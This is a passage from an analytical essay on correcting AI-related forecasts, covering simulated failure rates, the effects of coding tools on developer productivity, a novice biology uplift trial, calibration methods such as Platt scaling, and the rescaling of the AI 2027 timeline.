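To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Any difference from the actual rates then had to come mainly from the simulated environment, not from a change in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspected that the main cause was a mismatch between the software used for the simulation and the software used for real conversations, which it later fixed.

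Simulation is harder when a model can edit files or use online services, because the result of each action depends on the state of other systems. To simulate work by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated work for real work in 11.6% of comparisons. After the researchers gave that model the original records, the relevant code and other information, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

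Outside researchers usually can't obtain a company's private conversations, but they can use public datasets such as WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. Public data could therefore provide a rough independent check on common failures, at least for chatbots.

Even a realistic simulation of 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest selecting more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting for that selection. But if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, conversations with the predecessor may include none of the requests that will cause the new model's worst failures.

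## From benchmark gains to effects on work and the economy

To predict an AI system's effect on the economy from its benchmark score, a forecaster has to estimate how much usable work the score implies, how much time that work saves, how much output the saved time produces, and how that output affects the economy, for example through productivity growth. Each estimate has its own bias and needs its own correction.

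### A chain of ratios

In an invented example, benchmark scores suggest that a new AI system could do tasks that take a company's staff 1,000 hours a week. Half of its work is good enough to use, which leaves 500 hours. Staff need time to write instructions and check results, so they save only 40% of those hours, or 200. They turn only 30% of the saved time into extra output, because finished work has to wait for approval. The company gains 60 hours' worth of output a week.

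Each step is a ratio scaling, with factors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. An analyst who measured only the share of usable work and counted the remaining 500 hours as extra output would overestimate that output about eightfold. Using 0.5 for the other two steps as well would give 125 hours, about twice the right answer.

Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose the 95% interval for each factor runs from half to twice the estimate. If the errors are independent, their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the 95% interval for the product of *k* factors extends a factor of 2^√*k* either side of the estimate. For three factors this is 2^1.73, or about 3.3.

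Independence is a strong assumption, because an AI system with poor judgement might produce less usable work, need more checking and delay approval for longer. The table shows how such correlations affect the forecast, assuming normal errors on the logarithmic scale.

| What is uncertain | 95% interval (hours) | Chance of more than 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One factor only | 30 to 120 | 0.03% |
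| Three factors, independent errors | 18 to 200 | 2.5% |
| Three factors, errors correlated at 0.5 | 11 to 330 | 8% |
| Three factors, identical errors | 7.5 to 480 | 13% |

The central estimate is 60 hours in every row, but the chance of a very large gain varies by a factor of about 400.

### From passed tests to time saved

Software maintainers in METR's review would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Halving the benchmark's pass rate therefore gives a rough estimate of how many changes are usable, but it doesn't show how much time those changes would save.

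METR measured task time directly in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. According to Dubach, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed the developers to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

A ratio can't sensibly correct an estimate with the wrong sign. Dividing −19 by 20 gives a factor of about −0.95, which would turn a reported 40% gain into a 38% loss. Subtracting 39 percentage points would turn the same reported gain into a 1% gain, but a single trial can't show whether the error stays constant.

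The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who were also in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% cut (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their time on each task hard to record.

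This kind of selection removes the upper tail from the calibration sample. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for 70% of a developer's work by 5% and the time needed for the rest by 60%. The overall saving is 21.5%, but if she submits only the first kind of task, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing developers and tasks, and gets a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data. The author chose values to favour high speed-ups, so the 20% shows how much selection might matter and is not a best estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent AI models probably speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much.

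### From activity to output

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover everyone's ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review.

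The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI tools, but their estimates depend heavily on which comparison they use.

| Comparison | Pull requests relative to baseline |
|---|---|
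| Raw average | 2.09 |
| Change within developers, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing changes common to all developers in each month | 1.46 |
| Average effect of adoption, using only developers who had not yet adopted AI as controls | 1.14 to 1.18 |

He and colleagues use 1.46 as their main estimate, which attributes less than half of the raw 109% increase to AI. They think the two estimates in the last row understate an effect that grows with use, and neither was significant at the 5% level. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even the 1.46 estimate may not be purely causal. The company also paid for AI tools without usage limits, and the researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

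The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and the share of changes they later reversed did not increase. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying the share with a comment by the number of pull requests gives about eight commented pull requests per developer a month before and nine after. By this count, output rose by about 13%, compared with 109% when all pull requests are counted.

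Monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Estimating the economic effect would require subtracting this spending and the extra review time.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effects of AI tools from code changes to published software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. AI raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by as much as 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (published versions of software) by 30%.

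These totals add separate estimates for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The 30% includes nothing for agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves.

More app releases did not lead to more use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or users hadn't found them.

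In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller effect on output. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

### When old ratios go out of date

We can use the results for different tools to test whether a ratio from one generation of tools holds for the next. Suppose an analyst had measured the effects of autocomplete in 2022. Agents that work alongside developers later increased the number of changed lines 3.25 times as much as autocomplete had, so she might multiply all of autocomplete's other effects by 3.25 to estimate those of the agents.

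Demirer and colleagues used a different rule, in which human effort limits each stage of production. With the values they fitted to autocomplete, the standard form of their equation is

output = (0.75*u*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where *u* is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage, relative to its level before AI. Human effort stays fixed. Even if *u* became infinite, output would rise by only 59%, because people would still have to do their part. Applying the equation again at each later stage shrinks the gain further. The table compares both rules with what happened.

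| Outcome | Autocomplete, measured | Agents, constant ratio | Agents, production equation | Agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | – | – | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 165% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 117% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 36% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 44% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 33% | 9% | 20% |

The constant ratio was nearly right for commits, but it predicted only about half of the rise in pull requests and overestimated the rise in releases. The error for releases could be due to chance, because the autocomplete estimate has a standard error of 4 points, but the error for pull requests is too large to explain that way.

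The production equation's predictions were too low at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents helping with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, as well as writing code. A new AI system can therefore change a ratio by removing a bottleneck that limited the old one.

The ratio of commit gains to release gains also differs between tools of the same generation. Claude Code raised commits by 199% and releases by 29%. OpenAI's Codex raised commits by 94%, but its estimated effect on releases was 0.2%, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points.

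The two studies of developers differ on why the effects grow over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with accumulated use, reaching 1.51 times the baseline after three months and 1.99 times after nine, but they could not separate the effect of use from that of improvements in the AI models. Demirer and colleagues think better models explain most of the growth, because the earliest users of Claude Code became much more productive when Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete users showed no such growth while their model stayed the same, though there may also be less to learn about using autocomplete.

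If better models drive the growth, a new release could raise output within weeks, but if practice drives it, the gain will take months to appear and a short trial will underestimate it.

### From biology benchmarks to laboratory work

Ratios from software may not apply to physical work. AI models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which raises the concern that they could help beginners make viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

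The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that model the essential steps of producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The effect is very uncertain because there were so few successes. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

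Partial progress gives more information. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the main results were too sparse, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

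The trial also suggests where the benchmark gains disappeared. The models gave participants useful instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models dated from mid-2025, so neither 0.79 nor 1.4 is a safe correction factor for newer ones.

### What an average ratio can hide

Suppose AI raises output by an average of 30% across 100 teams. Every team might gain 30%, or 95 teams might gain 10% while five gain 410%. Both cases give the same average, but teams more than double their output only in the second. In that case, an analyst who measured 20 teams at random would have about a 32% chance of missing all five large gains and estimating an average gain of 10%.

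The method of averaging also affects the estimate. Demirer and colleagues average the developers' percentage gains. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%.

Their data show a milder version of this difference. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their usual number of commits gives about a 70% rise in total commits, compared with the reported average of 109%. A forecast of total output should start from the lower figure.

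The study is also poor evidence on extreme gains. Before fitting their estimates, Demirer and colleagues replaced values below the 1st percentile or above the 99th with the values at those percentiles. This makes the average more stable but caps the largest gains. App usage is better evidence on rare successes, since one very popular app could raise the total for its month. The flat totals suggest that AI had not yet produced many such apps, at least within three months of launch.

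### Productivity estimates from Claude conversations

Field trials cover only a few occupations. In November 2025, Anthropic used 100,000 conversations with its AI model Claude to estimate AI's effect on the whole US economy. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long the task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut this by about 80%.

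Anthropic then combined the tasks with a standard method known as Hulten's theorem:

total productivity gain = Σ *w* × log(time without AI / time with AI)

Here *w* is a task's share of all US wages, and the sum runs over all tasks. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations contributed zero. Spread over ten years, the gain came to 1.8% a year. The logarithm for a task with an 80% saving is log 5, or 1.61. If every covered task saved that much, covered tasks would need to make up about 11% of US wages to produce 1.8% a year.

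The calculation assumes that AI capabilities stay the same for ten years and that everyone adopts AI in that time. It also applies each task's estimated saving to every instance of the task, although people probably bring Claude the instances where they expect it to help most.

The time estimates are also biased. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. They had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so its estimates were too close together, and multiplying them all by the same ratio cannot correct that.

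Claude also had no information about work outside the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude but the user then spends 30 minutes checking the result, the time saving falls from 80% to 47%, and the task's contribution to the productivity formula falls by 61%.

### Adjusting for failed tasks

In January, Anthropic (2026) revised its estimate of productivity gains to allow for tasks that Claude fails. The Decoder reports that the company analysed a million conversations from the Claude app and a million API records, all from November 2025. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), the adjustment reduced the estimated gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the app and 1.0 for the API.

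This adjustment amounts to ratio scaling with factors of 0.67 and 0.56. It uses separate success rates for different tasks, which matters because Claude fails more often on complex work, where it also saves the most time. Suppose half of all tasks have a gain of 1 and a success rate of 90%, and half have a gain of 3 and a success rate of 30%. Multiplying the average gain (2) by the average success rate (60%) gives 1.2, but adjusting each task separately and then averaging gives 0.9.

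Multiplying a gain by the success rate assumes, among other things, that a failure neither saves nor wastes time. Anthropic's own summary gives a success rate of 66% for college-level tasks. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and users have to redo the failures by hand, the average time is 18 + 0.34 × 90, or about 49 minutes. The gain in the productivity formula is then 0.62, compared with 1.06 after multiplying by the success rate. Failures that leave the user with a useful draft would instead raise the gain.

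Claude also judged whether it had succeeded, so the success rates can have the same errors as other automated judgements. To measure these errors, people would need to check a random sample of tasks, ideally after using the results. Until recently, Anthropic had little information about what happened after a conversation ended. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first findings from a user survey meant to help fill that gap.

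Success rates can also change. The November sample predates Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced users were more likely to get successful results. A factor fitted to one month's models and users is therefore a weak basis for a ten-year forecast.

A single correction factor does not fit every occupation. In 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. After adjusting for success and for the time each task takes, the company found that some occupations, such as data entry and radiology, were much more affected than the task count suggested.

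### Predicting long-run effects with a surrogate index

Many economic effects take years to appear. The surrogate index, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed in 2019, estimates them from several short-run measures. It has three steps:

1. In older records that contain both, the analyst estimates the average long-run outcome for each combination of short-run measures and background characteristics.
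2. She uses this rule to predict a long-run outcome for everyone in a new trial.
3. She subtracts the average prediction for the control group from the average for the treated group.

Suppose that in older records, software teams with 20 pull requests a month published four releases over the next year, and every ten additional pull requests a month was associated with one more release. In a trial, teams with AI make 30 pull requests a month and teams without it make 20. The index predicts five releases over the next year with AI and four without.

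The prediction is right only if AI affects releases entirely through the measures in the index. Formally, if *Y* is the long-run outcome, *S* the short-run measures, *X* the background characteristics and *T* the treatment, the condition is

P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*)

Among similar teams with the same number of pull requests, those with AI must therefore later publish as many releases as those without it. The relation between pull requests and releases must also be the same in the trial as in the older records, which is the stationarity assumption again. The two groups must also be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures on average.

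He and colleagues found that pull requests at their company doubled while the number with written human comments barely rose, which is a reason to doubt the main condition. If releases depend on careful review, teams with AI might publish only 4.3 releases a year, and the index would overstate the effect by a factor of more than three. Adding the number of carefully reviewed pull requests to the index could correct this. If AI raised that number from 20 to 23, and every ten additional reviewed pull requests went with one more release, the index would correctly predict a gain of 0.3 releases a year.

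Other effects might not show up in any short-run measure. Anthropic notes that the largest gains from past technologies came after companies reorganised their work, which a trial of a few months would miss. Developers who rely on AI might also gradually lose skills, which would make the index too optimistic.

An analyst can test the condition once she has long-run outcomes for an earlier AI tool. She compares teams that used the tool with teams that didn't but had the same short-run measures. If their long-run outcomes differ, the index left something out. An index that passes this test for autocomplete may still fail for agents, which affect more stages of production.

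Like regression without added noise, the index predicts only averages, so it understates the tail. Suppose teams with an index of five releases actually publish numbers that follow a normal distribution with a mean of five and a standard deviation of 2. About 2.3% of them will publish more than nine, while the index alone would predict that none do. The analyst can estimate this spread from the older records and add it back, but only by assuming that AI doesn't change it.

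## Recalibrating the forecasts of people and AI systems

When no benchmark or trial addresses a question, analysts often ask people, and increasingly AI systems, for a probability. They can treat each forecaster as another proxy, with the stated probabilities as its values, the outcomes as the target, and resolved questions as the calibration sample. Recalibration fits a transfer function to the resolved questions and applies it to new forecasts.

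### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a straight line on the log-odds scale. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* the corrected one, then

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The intercept *a* corrects a lean towards "yes" or "no" by multiplying all the odds by the same factor. The slope *b* corrects over- or underconfidence. A slope above 1 moves every probability away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves it towards 50%.

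Suppose again that a forecaster's 90% events happen 70% of the time and her 10% events happen 30% of the time. The line that corrects her forecasts in log-odds has an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.39. It would turn her 1% forecasts into 14.5%, even though none of the forecasts used to fit it was below 10%.

Suppose another forecaster is too cautious, and an analyst fits a slope of 1.5 to her record. The table shows how this slope and two steeper ones change low probabilities.

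| Stated probability | Slope 1.5 | Slope 1.73 | Slope 2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 19% | 13% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.035% | 0.003% |

A slope of 1.5 on the log-odds scale lowers a 30% forecast to about 22% and a 1% forecast to about 0.1%. If most of the resolved questions had stated probabilities between 20% and 80%, those questions provide no direct evidence for the tenfold cut at 1%, which comes entirely from extending the fitted line.

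The slope is also uncertain. With 200 independent questions whose forecasts are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, a slope estimate of 1.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.0. Even if the line were exactly straight, a stated 1% could correspond to anything from 1% to 0.01%.

A mistaken correction would barely change the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy. If the true chance were 1% and the correction lowered the forecast to 0.1%, the expected score would rise by only 0.00008. Ruling out a 1% rate would again take about 300 questions of this kind in which the event never happened.

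### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. The analyst sorts the resolved questions by stated probability, replaces each probability with an observed frequency, and pools neighbouring frequencies that are in the wrong order.

Suppose a forecaster has answered 20 questions at each of five probabilities.

| Stated probability | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Isotonic correction |
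|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 3 of 20 | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 9 of 20 | 45% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 18 of 20 | 90% | 90% |

Like empirical quantile mapping, the method can fit any rising curve but is weak at the ends. Here it assigns zero probability to every event with a stated probability of 5% or less, although seeing no events in 20 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

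### Extremising a group's forecast

Extremising means moving a group's combined forecast away from 50%. A common method is to average the members' log-odds and multiply the result by a constant above 1. One justification is that members may know different things. If two people start from even odds and each sees a separate piece of evidence that favours an event by four to one, each will say 80%. Together, the two pieces favour the event by sixteen to one, or 94%. Averaging the log-odds gives 80%, and doubling that average gives 94%. If both people had seen the same evidence, 80% would already be right.

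The appendix to *AIA Forecaster* proves that averaging the log-odds of several forecasts and multiplying the average by a constant is a special case of Platt scaling. The average is the log-odds of a single forecast whose odds are the geometric mean of the individual forecasts' odds. Multiplying it by a constant is Platt scaling of that single forecast, with the constant as the slope and an intercept of zero.

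The choice of average matters most in the tail. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is 3.7%, and recalibrating with a slope of 1.5 lowers it to 0.75%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 1.0%, which the same slope lowers to 0.11%. Both averages are reasonable, but the recalibrated results differ by a factor of seven.

### Corrections tested on an AI forecaster

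In the AIA Forecaster, several AI agents search the news independently, a supervising agent resolves their disagreements, and Platt scaling adjusts the resulting forecast. Its developers at Bridgewater AIA Labs added Platt scaling because language models tend to hedge. For example, when asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would still stand a month later, one model lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely events.

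The developers used an intercept of zero and a slope of √3 (about 1.73), which came from earlier theoretical work. This raises a forecast of 97% to 99.8%. They compared this correction with others on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better. Without a correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed constant of √3 | Fitted to the other questions in the benchmark | Fitted to a different set of questions |
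|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremising | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Isotonic regression lost most of its benefit when the developers fitted it to different questions, and Platt scaling lost about half. The fixed slope did nearly as well as one fitted to the benchmark, so the developers kept it to avoid overfitting.

The largest improvements came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. A slope of √3 turns 70% into 81%, which lowers the average Brier score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. It also worsens individual forecasts that are on the wrong side of 50%. For example, if an event forecast at 40% happens, the corrected forecast would have been only 33%.

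These results provide little evidence about rare events. In hindsight, the best slope for the system would have been 2.27, which would have improved the score only modestly over √3. But a stated 1% becomes about 1 in 2,900 with a slope of √3 and about 1 in 34,000 with a slope of 2.27.

### Measured biases of AI forecasters

A slope alone can't correct a general lean towards "yes". The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a May 2026 study by Theodor Spiro, leaned that way by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If a model says 60% when the true chance is 48%, a slope of √3 with no intercept raises the forecast to 67%. Subtracting 12 points would fix that case but turn a 5% forecast into −7%. An intercept that lowers 60% to 48% would lower 5% only to 3.1%.

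Spiro's 568 questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly with more than 95% confidence. Since the errors on those questions were close to zero, the average overestimates on the rest must have been roughly 10 to 19 points. But excluding the flagged questions removes confident correct answers and keeps confident wrong ones, so it probably makes the models look worse than they are.

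The lean also varied by topic, from 7 points on geopolitics to 25 on technology, although the technology figure is based on only 24 questions. Correcting all topics with the same intercept would leave technology forecasts too high and could push geopolitical ones too low.

Asking several models may not help much. The errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the standard formula for averages, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). This weakens the case for extremising their average on the grounds that each has different information. However, part of the correlation is automatic, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. For example, two forecasters who said 50% to every question would have identical errors even if they had used different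 information.

These were older models without access to news, and newer systems do better. The AIA Forecaster's results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), professional forecasters had beaten the AI systems in every comparison Metaculus had run.

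### Fast growth and upper quantiles that run too high

More capable models can be worse at forecasting growth that might stop. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 29 language models for five quantiles of future values, from 0.1 to 0.9. They measured capability with Epoch's index and accuracy mainly with the CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution. The table gives rank correlations between capability and accuracy. A negative value means more capable models forecast worse.

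| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemic that grows exponentially, then declines | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth, then a fall | +0.61 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |

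In the simulations, capable models did better when growth before the break was linear, which suggests that the combination of accelerating growth and a sudden break causes the problem. Capable models detected exponential growth more readily and raised their 0.9 quantiles to follow it, while their 0.1 quantiles hardly moved. When growth stopped, the 0.9 quantiles were far above the outcome.

To check that capability itself was responsible for the larger errors after a break, Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without instruction tuning. Greater size and instruction tuning both increased the errors.

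When the researchers told the models that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models became more accurate than the less capable ones. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. One model wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

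None of this showed up in a score based on a single threshold. Suppose a series stands at 1,000 and two models both give a 50% chance that it will be higher in a year. The first model's 0.9 quantile is 5,000 and the second's is 50,000. If the outcome is 800, both get a Brier score of 0.25, but the quantile penalty (a tenth of the overshoot) is 420 for the first and 4,920 for the second. On the strategy game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The correlation also turned positive when the researchers calculated Brier scores from the same quantile forecasts that had done badly on CRPS. Platt scaling fitted to yes-or-no questions would therefore not have revealed the problem either.

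The researchers chose the house-price, COVID-19 and hyperinflation series because growth had broken down in each, so these series don't show how often such failures occur. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 outbreaks that weren't selected by severity. But a few enormous forecasts can still dominate a model's average CRPS, because the score is measured in cases.

An analyst who asks an AI system to forecast AI progress faces the same kind of series. Lowering the forecast's upper quantiles would improve it if growth broke but worsen it if growth continued. In the measles data, the capable models' higher 0.9 quantiles were closer to the peaks of severe outbreaks but too high for the more common mild ones. A correction fitted only to series that crashed would remove the part of the forecast that is right when a series doesn't crash.

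### People's record on AI progress

People have more often erred in the other direction on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. At the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the average probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later occurred.

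| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. They were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general, so a single correction for pessimism would not fix all their forecasts.

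The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys of a standing panel found more forecasts that fell below the outcome. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 12% to 62%, and taking the best score of any model favors lucky results.

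*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, but on 8 May, before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months, slower than the 131 days METR had measured for 50% horizons since 2023.

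Forecasts do not all err in the same direction. A forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

### Whether past underestimates justify a correction

The same advances in language models drove all four results, so as evidence of bias they are much closer to one observation than to four. If the superforecasters' four probabilities had been right and the events independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. If the probabilities were right but one surprise could produce all four events, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. For the experts, the equivalent figures are 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

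The four events also can't determine the size of a correction. Because all four happened, an intercept fitted to them would increase without limit, so the analyst has to decide what probability such events deserved. Suppose she thinks 50% would have been right where superforecasters said 9.7%. She would then multiply all their odds by 9.3. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance. Her correction would raise that to 8.6%. If she thinks 90% would have been right, it would rise to 46%.

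A correction can also be out of date by the time it is applied. Before November 2022, the Metaculus community had overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points on Spiro's 16 technology questions. On the eight that resolved afterwards, it underestimated that chance by 8 points. Subtracting the old bias would have increased the underestimate to 33 points. Both samples are tiny, so the reversal may be chance, but an analyst at the time would have had only the first sample.

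Forecasters may also have corrected themselves. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Applying a correction from 2022 to their new forecasts could correct for the same error twice.

For benchmark results a year or two ahead, the repeated underestimates justify giving more weight to a simple continuation of the trend. In the 2022 tournament, extrapolating the trend was more accurate than the individual forecasters, and the group's median was no more accurate than the extrapolation. The underestimates are a much weaker reason to move forecasts of AGI. The panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100, under a definition that covers nearly all non-physical work. Four benchmark results don't measure the error in such a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute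 also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so it can't use that accuracy to decide whose long-run views to trust.

### Dividing a timeline by the observed pace

A forecaster who has published a detailed scenario can correct its speed instead of its probabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario that came out in April 2025, describes a takeoff during 2027, from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), its creators compare the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario, and stretch the remaining dates accordingly:

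new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

They don't state the starting point, but their results fit April 2025. In the scenario, the takeoff begins 21 months after that date and ends 33 months after it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, these become 28 and 44 months, so the takeoff would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

An analyst who applies the formula later still needs to count from the scenario's original start date. In April 2026, nine months remained until the scenario's January 2027 date. Dividing that by 0.75 would give April 2027, which is four months too early because it ignores the three months by which real progress had already fallen behind the scenario.

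The 75% figure is the mean of 15 individual predictions. Seven of them concern computing power, so the project prefers to average within categories first, which gives about 65%. The table shows the dates for the project's different averages.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 65% | Project's main estimate | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
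| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

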